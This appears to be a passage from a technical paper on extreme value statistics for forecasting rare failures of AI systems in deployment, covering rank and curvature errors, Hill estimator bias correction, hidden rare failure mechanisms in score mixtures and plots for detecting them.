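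A mean square error of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 units, or 0.8 in ψ in the example where −log p halves with each factor of ten. If the riskiest prompt has a true p of one in a thousand, a forecast with ψ too high by 0.8 gives 4.5%, and one with ψ too low by 0.8 gives about one in five million. Ordinary noise in ten scores can therefore produce an underestimate by a factor of several thousand, even when the tail is perfectly straight and there is only one mechanism. This makes a single miss of that size weak evidence of a hidden mechanism.

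### Curvature

The rank error would remain even if the tail were exactly exponential. When it isn't, using a straight line adds another error. The line tends to predict scores that are too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because scores then rise more and more slowly with depth, and too low if the tail is heavier, because they then rise faster and faster.

The next table shows the effect without sampling noise. In each row, a straight line passes through the true one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores and extends to one in ten million.

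| Tail | Q(100) | Q(1,000) | Line's forecast of Q(10 million) | True Q(10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 6.15 | 5.20 |
| Exponential | 5.00 | 7.00 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 68.9 | 181 |
| Power law, ξ = 0.5 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 118 | 3,162 |

The lognormal scores are the exponentials of the normal ones, so both rows rank the inputs identically. Changing only the scale turned an overestimate into an underestimate. The choice between the two common scales for probabilities also affects the error. If a tail is straight in ψ, it bends downward on the logit scale when p is small, so a line fitted to logits will predict probabilities that are too high, as in the earlier comparison of the two scales.

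Engineers describe the same property through the hazard rate, which for a light bulb is the chance of burning out in the next hour if it has lasted until now. Exponential lifetimes have a constant hazard. Bulbs that wear out have a rising hazard, so a straight line fitted to the longest lifetimes in a small batch tends to overestimate the longest lifetime in a large one. A falling hazard tends to have the opposite effect. Neither result is guaranteed, because the curvature error also depends on where the top scores happen to fall.

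A larger evaluation set reduces the curvature error relative to the rank error for some tails, since the fit then uses deeper and straighter parts of the curve, but the improvement can be slow. For lognormal scores, the relative curvature q″/q′ shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log M), so going from ten thousand evaluation inputs to ten billion reduces it by a factor of only about 1.6. For a power law it does not shrink, because q(y) is proportional to $e^{\xi y}$ and q″/q′ equals ξ at every depth. The split into rank and curvature errors also no longer holds in that case, and the remainder can be as large as the rank error.

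### How many top scores to use

The choice of k trades noise against bias for the tail line too, with the bias coming from curvature. Raising k from 10 to 100 reduces the noise in the slope, but it also doubles the depth range of the fit, from about 2.3 to 4.6. The slope in the added, shallower part may differ from the slope at deployment depth.

Suppose that 10,000 scores follow a normal distribution, and that the evaluator fits an exponential tail to the top k excesses to forecast the one-in-ten-million score, which is really 5.20. The approximate errors are:

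| k | Average error | Standard deviation of the forecast | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 30 | +0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | +1.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | +2.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The total error is lowest near k = 30, but finding that value required knowing the true distribution. With a straighter tail, a larger k would be better. The bottom row, k = 1,000, is the most misleading for an evaluator who looks only at the spread of her forecasts, because repeated evaluations would agree closely with one another while all being far from the truth.

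### The error in a fitted shape

Peaks over threshold estimates the bend instead of assuming that there is none, so it can remove much of the curvature error. In exchange, it adds noise. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, proved that for large k and a true shape above −1/2, the estimate of ξ is approximately normal with a standard error of

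$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}},$$

provided that the threshold is high enough for the bias to be negligible. When ξ is near zero, the standard error is about 0.1 for 100 excesses. For ten it is roughly 0.3, although the approximation is poor with so few. The invented sample of ten scores gave ξ = −0.29 when the truth was 0, which is within one standard error.

Extrapolation magnifies an error of 0.1 in the shape. If the scale is 1 and the shape is zero, only one in a thousand of the inputs above the threshold will have an excess greater than log 1,000 = 6.9. The table shows what happens to this forecast if the shape is estimated from 100 excesses and the estimate is one standard error too low or too high. The last column assumes that the system fails whenever the excess is above 6.9.

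| Shape ξ | Forecast excess | Predicted failures per million inputs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 0 (true value) | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 5,200 |

The high estimate overstates the number of failures about fivefold, while the low one understates it by a factor of about 125. With only ten excesses, moving the shape by one standard error in each direction gives forecasts from 2.8 to 25. Getting a standard error of 0.05 for a shape near zero takes 400 excesses, or 40,000 evaluation inputs if the threshold is at the top 1%.

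The scale is also uncertain. Its estimate tends to be too low when the shape estimate is too high, which offsets part of the error. With 100 excesses, the forecast of 6.9 has a standard error of about 1.8 when both uncertainties are included. If the evaluator fixes the shape at zero, the standard error falls to 0.7, but the forecast again has the full curvature error.

These formulas assume that every score is correct. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) shows that a single extreme enough score can move the maximum likelihood estimates arbitrarily far, although its influence grows only with the logarithm of the score. This can happen by accident in AI evaluation, for instance when software rounds a probability to exactly 1 and ψ becomes infinite. The evaluator should therefore inspect the top few inputs before fitting anything to their scores.

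### Correcting the bias of the Hill estimator

For power-law tails, the Hill estimator is less noisy than a generalized Pareto fit, with a standard error of ξ/√k. *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (2009) gives an example with ξ = 0.5, where the Hill estimator's variance is 0.25/k and the generalized Pareto fit's is nine times as large. But the Hill estimator is biased unless the power law holds exactly from the threshold up.

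To describe this bias, statisticians add a second term to the power law. In many common heavy-tailed distributions,

$$Q(n)\approx C\,n^{\xi}\left(1+\frac{\xi\beta}{\rho}\,n^{\rho}\right),$$

where ρ is negative, so the correction in parentheses fades as n grows. The parameter β determines its size, and ρ how quickly it fades. The leading bias of the Hill estimator is then

$$\frac{\xi\beta}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{M}{k}\right)^{\rho}.$$

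For a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and ξ = 1, Q(n) is exactly n − 1, so β = 1, ρ = −1, and the formula gives a bias of k/(2M). With 1,000 scores and k = 100, the bias is about 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Increasing k to 200 raises the bias to about 0.10 and lowers the standard error to 0.07. If an evaluator applies the Hill estimator to $e^{\psi}$, this bias is the curvature error on the ψ scale, since both measure how far the logarithm of the score departs from a straight line in depth.

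A bias-reduced estimator estimates β and ρ from a larger group of top scores and subtracts the bias. The standard corrected version multiplies the Hill estimate by

$$1-\frac{\hat\beta}{1-\hat\rho}\left(\frac{M}{k}\right)^{\hat\rho}.$$

In the example with k = 200, this correction lowers the average estimate from 1.10 to 0.99. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes, 2026) compares it with newer ones. The newer estimators average powers of the log excesses instead of the log excesses themselves, and some also change the form of the correction. The comparison used 2,500 simulated samples from each of four distributions at several sample sizes. The table gives the root mean squared error in ξ for samples of 1,000, with each estimator at its best k.

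| Distribution | True ξ | Hill | Corrected Hill | Best newer estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Burr | 1 | 0.138 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Generalized Pareto | 1 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Absolute value of t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

The basic correction provided most of the gain, and the gain varied a lot between distributions. The bias-reduced estimates also stayed near the truth over a much wider range of k. This is useful because an evaluator with one sample cannot find the best k by simulation. No estimator was best for all four distributions.

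The evaluator still has to choose an estimator, and that choice can matter more than the reported uncertainty. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues also applied ten estimators to 5,844 daily flows of the Whiteadder river in Britain. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.475 to 0.565, while the standard errors were all about 0.01 or 0.02. When the forecast is for a flow 1,000 times rarer, a ξ of 0.475 multiplies the flow by 27 and a ξ of 0.565 multiplies it by 50. The standard errors are probably too small, because their formula treats the days as independent and high flows tend to last for several days.

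Bias can also make a confidence interval misleading. *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (Li, Peng and Nadarajah, 2008) studies versions of the Hill estimator that measure scores from a lower score in the sample instead of from zero. Adding a constant to every score then doesn't change the estimate, which would suit AI risk scores that have no natural zero. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the version without bias correction contained the true shape only about 70% of the time for Burr and Fréchet data. The corrected version's intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, but with 2,000 observations they were more than three times as wide.

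Some evaluators may have kept only the worst score from each batch of tests. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (Neves and Xu, 2025) provides a method for such data. It divides the observations into blocks, takes the maximum of each, and applies the Hill estimator to the largest of these maxima. The estimator does not need large blocks, and it has a bias-reduced version. Like the other Hill-type methods, it requires a power-law tail. Its bias correction also requires the departure from the power law to fade smoothly in the way ρ describes.

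*Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues, 2018) relaxes both requirements. It extends bias reduction to generalized Pareto fits with any shape above −1/2, and one version estimates the form of the departure from the data instead of assuming it. This version takes much more computation, and its theoretical properties are hard to establish. Reducing bias can also increase variance. For a related method that fits an extended power law, the paper gives a variance four times the Hill estimator's when ρ = −1, and more when ρ is closer to zero. Other methods avoid the extra variance by making further assumptions about the tail.

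None of these corrections can reveal a mechanism missing from the evaluation set, but they can make a change within the observed tail easier to see. In Beirlant and colleagues' example of Belgian car insurance claims, the plain Hill estimates drift as k changes and never settle. The bias-reduced estimates stay near 0.5 when the fit uses at least the top 200 claims, and fall to between 0.3 and 0.4 when it uses fewer. Beirlant and colleagues remark that mixtures in the far tail are quite common in insurance claims.

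## When a second failure mechanism makes the forecast wrong

A second mechanism makes the forecast wrong when it produces the worst deployment scores but few or none of the top k scores that the evaluator fits. The risk depends largely on Me, the average number of inputs affected by the rarer mechanism in an evaluation set of size M, where e is the share of all inputs it affects. If Me is far below 1, the evaluator will probably see none of these inputs, and the forecast may be far too low. If Me is near 1, one or two rare inputs can change the forecast substantially. If Me is well above k, the top k scores may all come from the rare mechanism, in which case the evaluator extrapolates the correct tail. But this requires the rare inputs to outscore the common ones within the evaluation set, and they may do so only at scores too high for a set of that size to reach.

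### How often the evaluation set misses the mechanism

Each evaluation input avoids the rare mechanism with probability 1 − e, so all M of them avoid it with probability $(1-e)^M$. At least one of the N deployment inputs comes from it with probability $1-(1-e)^N$. The two sets are independent, so the probability that the mechanism is missing from the evaluation set but present in deployment is

$$(1-e)^M\left(1-(1-e)^N\right)\approx \exp(-Me)\left(1-\exp(-Ne)\right).$$

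The table gives this probability for 10,000 evaluation inputs and ten billion deployment inputs.

| Share of inputs affected | Expected number in evaluation | Expected number in deployment | Chance that the mechanism is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 million | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
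| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 10% |

When N is much larger than M, the chance is above one half for any e between about 0.7/N and 0.7/M. This range spans a factor of N/M, the same factor as the extrapolation. A forecast that extrapolates by a factor of a million is therefore vulnerable to hidden mechanisms over a millionfold range of rates. Doubling the evaluation set only halves the upper end of that range.

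### The occupancy error

Suppose that the evaluation set contains no rare inputs. Let B be the highest deployment score from the common mechanism and R the highest from the rare one. The highest deployment score is the larger of the two, which equals B + max(R − B, 0). Schwarzer and Niekum use this to split the forecast error:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest score}=(\text{forecast}-B)-\max(R-B,\,0).$$

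The first part is the error the evaluator would make if only the common mechanism existed, and it includes the rank and curvature errors. The second part is the occupancy error, which can only make the forecast too low.

In the earlier example with adversarial prompts, ordinary scores rise by 2 points for each factor of ten in rarity, and one prompt in a million is adversarial. Suppose the adversarial scores are normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 3. Among ten billion deployment prompts, the highest ordinary score will be about 21.5 and the highest of the 10,000 adversarial scores about 31.6, so the occupancy error is about 10 points. With k = 10, the tail line's upward bias at this distance is about 3.9 points, which offsets less than half of the occupancy error.

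If the adversarial scores had a mean of 5 instead of 20, their highest would be about 16.6. The mechanism would still be hidden, but it would not affect the worst score, so there would be no occupancy error. The rare mechanism has about Ne chances to produce a high score and the common one has about N, so the rare mechanism affects the worst score roughly when its one-in-Ne score is higher than the common mechanism's one-in-N score. With Ne = 3, an ordinary rare input must outscore the most extreme common input in the whole deployment for the rare mechanism to matter.

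Changing k, the plotting positions or the tail model does not remove the occupancy error, because every fit still uses only common scores. Calibration has the same limitation. An evaluator who has made many forecasts can correct the next one by their average error, or by a linear function of the forecast. But two systems with the same common scores get the same forecast, even if only one of them has a dangerous rare mechanism. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no correction based on the forecast alone can distinguish them.

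Checking that the evaluation inputs resemble the deployment inputs may not help either, as an example from Schwarzer and Niekum shows. Suppose the evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the deployment scores follow the same distribution except that two inputs in a billion score 120.7 points higher. The one-in-a-billion score is then 20.7 in evaluation and at least 120.7 in deployment. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, two common measures of the difference between distributions, are both below one millionth.

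A bound on the tails themselves would be more useful. If the evaluator knows that high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation distribution, she can forecast for 10N inputs instead of N. She would need outside knowledge of the inputs to justify such a bound, because it covers scores beyond any she has observed.

Distribution shift can make the evaluator more likely to miss the rare mechanism, because the mechanism may affect a smaller share of evaluation inputs than of deployment inputs. If the evaluation source cannot produce inputs that the mechanism affects, she will miss it however many inputs she scores.

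### One or two rare inputs in the evaluation set

When Me is near 1, the forecast depends heavily on how many rare inputs happen to be in the evaluation set. In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores run from 5.05 to 7.50. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 comes from a rare mechanism whose scores are normally distributed with mean 15 and standard deviation 2. The true one-in-ten-million score is then 22.4. The table shows the tail line's forecast when rare inputs with scores typical of their mechanism replace the lowest of those ten scores.

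| Rare inputs in the evaluation set | Probability | Three highest scores | Forecast of Q(10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 7.5, 6.6, 6.2 | 17 |
| One | 37% | 15.0, 7.5, 6.6 | 57 |
| Two | 18% | 16.1, 13.9, 7.5 | 69 |

None of these forecasts is close to the truth. If the sample contains no rare input, the line extends the wrong tail and the forecast is too low. If it contains one or two, the line is fitted as if the gap between the mechanisms were part of a steady rise in score, so it rises by a similar amount for every further factor of ten in rarity. Deleting the outlying score would not solve the problem, because the forecast would go back to about 17.

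A second evaluation set could therefore give a very different forecast for the same system. An evaluator who sees one isolated high score learns that the second mechanism exists, but learns little about the shape of its tail.

### Many rare inputs, but too few high scores

Suppose instead that Me is 100 and that the rare inputs score higher than nearly all the common ones. The top ten scores are then the top tenth of the rare mechanism's scores, so the forecast has only the usual errors of forecasting a single mechanism.

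If the rare inputs don't outscore the common ones at the levels that the evaluation set reaches, even a hundred of them may not be enough. Consider a mixture of two exponential distributions. The common mechanism has rate 1, so its survival function is exp(−x), and the rare one has rate 0.5 and affects one input in 1,000:

$$S(x)=0.999\exp(-x)+0.001\exp(-x/2).$$

The second term starts much smaller but shrinks more slowly. The two terms are equal when exp(x/2) = 999, at a score of x = 2 log 999 ≈ 13.8. Above this crossover level, the rare mechanism produces more of the high scores than the common one. Only about two inputs in a million score above it.

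| n | Q(n) from the common mechanism alone | True Q(n) | Share of scores above Q(n) from the rare mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 27% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 14.8 | 62% |
| 10 million | 16.1 | 18.6 | 92% |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 23.0 | 99% |

An evaluation set of 100,000 inputs contains about 100 rare ones, but on average only one of them scores among the ten highest. A straight line through the true one-in-10,000 and one-in-100,000 scores predicts a one-in-100-million score of 19.4, far below the true 23.0. The evaluator would need five million inputs to get about ten scores above the crossover level.

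The error is larger when expressed as a number of failures. If the system fails whenever an input scores above 18.4, the common mechanism alone would cause 100 failures in ten billion inputs, while the mixture would cause about 1,100.

In this example, the survival at the crossover level is about 2e², where e is the fraction of inputs that the rare mechanism affects. A mechanism that affects one input in 10,000 would therefore cross over at about one in 50 million, a hundred times rarer than in the table. The crossover also depends on the difference between the rates. If the mechanism in the table had a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would cross over at about one in 500 trillion inputs, and the evaluator could ignore it when forecasting the worst of ten billion. For a mechanism to cause a large error, its crossover level must lie above the scores that the evaluator fits but well below the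 worst deployment score.

The bend occurs because the mixture's hazard rate at each score is the average of 1 and 0.5, weighted by each mechanism's share of the inputs that score higher. As *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains, this hazard rate falls steadily towards the smaller rate. At the one-in-10,000 score it is still 0.95, which is hard to distinguish from 1 with ten scores, and at the one-in-100-million score it is 0.505.

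The same effect appears in hard drive records. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that a fleet that mixes several drive models, each with a constant failure rate, appears to have a high failure rate early in life that no individual drive has. The weaker models fail first, so the survivors are increasingly from the stronger ones. The paper contrasts such mixtures with competing risks, where every drive faces every failure mechanism and fails from whichever acts first.

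An AI system could have something similar to competing risks if every prompt can cause a failure in either of two ways. If the risk score is the higher of the two mechanisms' scores, and the two scores are independent, then S = S₀ + S₁ − S₀S₁. High in the tail, S is almost exactly S₀ + S₁, so the second mechanism can again account for most of the tail above a crossover level.

### What the Hill estimator measures in a mixture

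Power-law tails can give larger errors. Let the common mechanism have a tail index of 5 and the rare one an index of 2, with one input in 100 coming from the rare mechanism. For scores of 1 and above,

$$S(x)=0.99\,x^{-5}+0.01\,x^{-2}.$$

The crossover level is the cube root of 99, about 4.6, and about one input in 1,070 scores above it. The rare mechanism determines the far tail, so the true shape parameter ξ is 1/2.

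With enough scores above a threshold u, the Hill estimator approaches the expected log excess, the mean of log(X/u). Let $\pi_1(u)$ be the share of scores above u that come from the rare mechanism, and $\pi_2(u)$ the share from the common one. The average over all scores above u is the average within each mechanism, weighted by these shares:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\log\frac{X}{u}\,\middle|\,X>u\right]=\pi_1(u)\,m_1(u)+\pi_2(u)\,m_2(u),$$

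where $m_j(u)$ is the mean log excess for mechanism j. If a mechanism follows a power law with index α, the share of its scores above u that also exceed u·exp(t) is exp(−αt). Its log excesses are therefore exponential with mean 1/α = ξ. Substituting this for each mechanism gives

$$\text{Hill target}=\pi_1(u)\,\xi_1+\pi_2(u)\,\xi_2.$$

So the Hill estimator's target is the average of the two shapes, weighted by each mechanism's share of the scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 3, the common mechanism produces 79% of those scores and the rare one 21%, so the target is 0.79 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.264. Weissman's formula then forecasts a one-in-100-million score of about 97, while the true value is 1,000.

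| Threshold | Share from the rare mechanism | Hill target | Forecast of Q(100 million) | Evaluation inputs needed for 100 scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.222 | 57 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.264 | 97 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.367 | 304 | 140,000 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.473 | 815 | 910,000 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.496 | 978 | 4 million |

More data at the same threshold would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. With 100,000 evaluation inputs, about 520 score above 3, and the usual standard error is about 0.012. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.24 to 0.29, far below the true value of 0.5. If the system fails when the score exceeds 97, the forecast is about 100 failures in ten billion inputs, while the true number is about 10,600.

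*Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) examines an equal mixture of two power laws, for which the local tail index, the slope of the tail at the threshold, is a weighted average of the two values of α. The same holds for unequal shares. In the example, the weighted average of 5 and 2 at a threshold of 3 is 4.36, which corresponds to a ξ of 0.23. The Hill target is higher because it averages over all the scores above the threshold, including those further out, where the rare mechanism dominates. But it is still less than halfway from the common mechanism's shape of 0.2 to the true shape of 0.5.

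Taking logarithms turns the power laws into exponentials with rates 5 and 2, so the power-law problem is the earlier exponential problem on another scale. The same result holds for exponential mechanisms in ψ when the evaluator applies the Hill estimator to exp(ψ).

### How quickly the rare mechanism takes over

The second-order parameter ρ, used earlier to describe the Hill estimator's bias, shows how quickly a mixture settles into its final power law. Let α₁ be the smaller tail index, and suppose it belongs to the rare mechanism. Factoring out the heavier tail gives

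$$S(x)=e\,x^{-\alpha_1}\left(1+\frac{1-e}{e}\,x^{-(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)}\right).$$

The second term in the parentheses disappears as x grows. Without it, setting S(x) = 1/n would give $x=(en)^{1/\alpha_1}$. Putting that value back into the small term gives the approximation

$$Q(n)\approx(en)^{1/\alpha_1}\left(1+\frac{1-e}{\alpha_1 e}\,(en)^{-(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)/\alpha_1}\right).$$

The correction shrinks as a power of n, and that power is the second-order parameter:

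$$\rho=-\frac{\alpha_2-\alpha_1}{\alpha_1}=1-\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}.$$

Statisticians call distributions with an expansion of this form the Hall class, and Charpentier and Flachaire note that it includes mixtures of two exact power laws. Some authors instead define ρ by how the correction fades as the score x increases, which gives ρ = α₁ − α₂. In the example, ρ is −1.5 by the first convention and −3 by the second, so an evaluator who takes ρ from another source needs to check which convention that source uses.

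When the indices are similar, ρ is close to zero and the correction fades slowly. Raising n by a factor of ten shrinks the correction about 32-fold with indices of 5 and 2, but only by about a fifth with 2.2 and 2. Similar indices also make the tail index harder to estimate. According to *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient* (2013), the error in the estimated index falls in proportion to $M^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, where β measures how close the tail is to an exact power law and equals −ρ for these mixtures. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 460 times as much data with indices of 5 and 2, and a trillion times as much with 2.2 and 2.

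Slow convergence does not always make the forecast bad. In the next table, the rare mechanism's index stays at 2 and its share at one in 100, and only the common mechanism's index changes.

| Common index α₂ | ρ | Survival at the crossover level | Q(100 million) from the common mechanism alone | True Q(100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | 1 in 1,070 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 in 490,000 | 464 | 1,046 |
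| 2.2 | −0.1 | 1 in 4.5 × 10²¹ | 4,330 | 4,410 |

In the last row, almost no amount of data would reveal the final index, but using the common one changes the forecast by only about 2% because the two mechanisms still behave alike at deployment depth, where the scores matter to an evaluator. The middle row is more dangerous because an evaluation set of 10,000 inputs would probably show no sign of the crossover, and the forecast would be too low by more than half.

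The approximation for the Hill estimator's bias also becomes inaccurate below the crossover level. In the main example, at a threshold of 10, it gives a bias of −0.034, close to the true −0.027. At a threshold of 3, it gives −11, when the true bias is −0.24. Bias-reduced estimators rely on the approximation holding for the scores they use, which is a reason for caution with them. *Progression* (2024) makes the related, more general point that for some distributions, extrapolated forecasts are reliable only out to a level that depends on the second-order behavior.

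### When many mechanisms look like a power law

A mixture can also make forecasts too high. Suppose that there are many mechanisms, each with exponential scores but with a different rate λ, and that the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b. Averaging over the mechanisms gives

$$S(x)=\int_0^\infty \exp(-\lambda x)\,\frac{b^a\lambda^{a-1}\exp(-b\lambda)}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda=\left(1+\frac{x}{b}\right)^{-a}.$$

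This is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/a and σ = b/a. The mixture has a power-law tail even though every mechanism in it has a light tail. *Parameter variability can produce heavy tails in a model* (2025), a paper on how far organisms travel before settling, credits this standard result to a 1968 paper by Harris and Singpurwalla.

For a gamma distribution, 1/a is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If the rates average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, ξ is therefore 0.25, and the one-in-100-million score is 396. A single exponential mechanism with rate 1 would give 18.4.

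The power law continues forever only because the gamma distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero. With a finite number of mechanisms, the one with the smallest rate eventually dominates the tail, which becomes exponential again. But if the top evaluation scores come from the region where the dominant mechanism changes, the tail there resembles a power law. An evaluator who fits a positive ξ to those scores and extrapolates will forecast scores that are too high.

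For the exponential mixture with rates 1 and 0.5, suppose an evaluator has enough data to learn the true scores at one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million, which are 11.8, 14.8 and 18.6. The score rises by 2.95 over the first factor of ten and by 3.82 over the second, which matches a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0.11. Extending that tail gives a one-in-ten-billion score of 38.2, but the true score is 32.2. Inputs above 38.2 are about 20 times rarer than forecast. A straight line through the last two points gives 30.1, which is too low. The same mixture can therefore make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the fit and on where the top scores lie relative to the crossover level.

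Even a very large sample may not show which kind of tail the data have. *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (Townsend, Osherson and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture of four exponentials with physicists' usual formula, a modified power law with a cutoff at the collision energy, on 28.6 million particle collisions recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. The two curves were similar throughout the observed range. They scored almost equally on one standard criterion for choosing between models, but the usual formula scored clearly better on another, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. On another dataset of only 5,036 collisions, two exponentials fitted about as well as four rival formulas. Fits that agree this closely within the observed range can still diverge beyond it, and an AI evaluator with a few thousand scores has much less data to choose between them.

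### Mechanisms with a ceiling

A mechanism may have a ceiling on the scores it can produce. In a game of limited length, for example, an agent's result can fall only so far short of the best possible one. A ceiling can also come from the way a failure arises. Suppose a kind of prompt works only if a model interprets an ambiguous word in a particular way, which it does half the time. The elicitation probability then cannot exceed 0.5, and ψ cannot exceed 0.37.

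If the ceiling lies beyond the evaluation scores, a straight extension goes past it. Suppose scores have a ceiling of 10 and S(x) = (1 − x/10)⁵. The one-in-100 score is 6.0 and the one-in-1,000 score is 7.5. A line through these two points predicts a one-in-ten-million score of 13.4, but the true score is 9.6. A generalized Pareto fit with a negative shape could represent this tail.

A heavy tail that later reaches a ceiling is harder to fit. As Townsend and colleagues point out, a single generalized Pareto distribution must have either a positive shape, which has no upper limit, or a negative one, which misses the heavy part. In the Belgian car insurance data, for example, extending the heavier shape fitted to the top several hundred claims might overestimate the largest ones. Shape estimates from only the very largest claims are lower, but they are also the noisiest.

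When one mechanism's scores have a ceiling, another mechanism can still produce scores above it. Suppose that 1% of inputs come from a mechanism with scores spread evenly between 10 and 12, and the rest come from a second mechanism with exponentially distributed scores of rate 1. An evaluation set of 10,000 inputs will contain about 100 scores between 10 and 12 and has a 94% chance of containing none above 12. A flexible fit to the top scores would then probably suggest a ceiling near 12. But about 61,000 of ten billion deployment inputs would score above 12, all from the second mechanism. The evaluation set has plenty of inputs from both mechanisms, but the fit uses only the top scores, which come almost entirely from the bounded one.

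### Which errors an evaluator can see

For each condition, the table lists the direction of the error it adds to the ordinary single-mechanism errors and what an evaluator might notice in the scores.

| Condition | Error in the forecast | What the evaluation scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Me far below 1, Ne above 1, and the rare mechanism has the highest deployment score | Too low | Nothing |
| Me far below 1, but the common mechanism still has the highest deployment score | None added to the worst-score forecast | Nothing |
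| Me near 1, and rare inputs score far above the rest | Too low if the set contains none; often much too high if it contains one or two | Nothing, or one or two isolated high scores |
| Many rare inputs, but the crossover level is above the top k scores | Too low if deployment reaches well past the crossover | At most a slight upward bend; the rare inputs' scores look ordinary |
| Top k scores on both sides of the crossover level | Straight line tends to be too low; a fit with positive ξ can be too high | An upward bend, if there are enough scores |
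| Top k scores all from the mechanism that also dominates in deployment | None added | An apparently single tail |
| Many light-tailed mechanisms with a limited spread of rates | Too high if the evaluator extends a fitted power law far enough | A tail that is hard to tell from a power law |
| Ceiling beyond the evaluation scores | Straight line too high | A downward bend, if scores come close enough to the ceiling |
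| Top k scores from a bounded mechanism, while another has no ceiling | Too low if the fit includes the ceiling | High scores bunched below a limit |

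## Testing a sample of scores for a mixture

An evaluator can look for a second mechanism in the scores she already has, first with plots and then with formal tests. Statisticians developed most of these methods for choosing a threshold, and *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 of them. Most check whether a single tail model fits the scores above a threshold. In a mixture, the result often changes with the threshold, but noise or an unsuitable scale can also cause this.

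The checks are easier to compare on one example. Suppose that scores from a common mechanism are exponential with mean 1, and that one input in 100 comes from a rarer mechanism whose scores are exponential with mean 2.5:

$$S(x)=0.99\,e^{-x}+0.01\,e^{-0.4x}.$$

This is the earlier mixture of power laws with indices 5 and 2, after taking logarithms and rescaling. On this scale, the crossover level is 7.7. The table gives the values that the plots would show with unlimited data. The last column gives the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as the excesses.

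| n | Q(n) | Share of higher scores from the rare mechanism | Hazard rate | Mean excess | Approximate ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 4% | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 15% | 0.91 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 49% | 0.71 | 1.73 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 11.7 | 92% | 0.45 | 2.38 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 17.3 | 99.7% | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

### Plots of the scores

The first plot shows the logarithm of the survival function against the score, and is the same plot used for the tail line. An exponential tail gives a straight line. In the example the line bends, because the score rises by more with each factor of ten in rarity. It rises by 2.4 points from one input in 10 to one in 100, then by 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 points over the next three factors of ten. The bend is gradual because the rare mechanism takes over slowly, producing 10% of the scores above the level that one input in 50 exceeds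 and 90% of those above the level that one in 8,300 exceeds. If the rare inputs scored far above all the others, the plot would instead be flat across the gap between the two groups.

A single lognormal or power-law tail also bends this way, and switching between logits and ψ can add or remove curvature. A sharp corner is stronger evidence of a mixture, because a smooth change of scale cannot create one. The top two or three points are weak evidence because they often stray from a straight line by chance. The depth of the highest score has a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 0.32 for the tenth highest.

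The mean excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which the scores above it exceed it. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so it is flat for an exponential tail. For a mixture of two exponential mechanisms, the plot rises from one flat level to another, here from about 1 to 2.5. But the evaluator can recognise the upper level only if she has many scores above the crossover. Without them, the rise looks like that of a single heavy tail.

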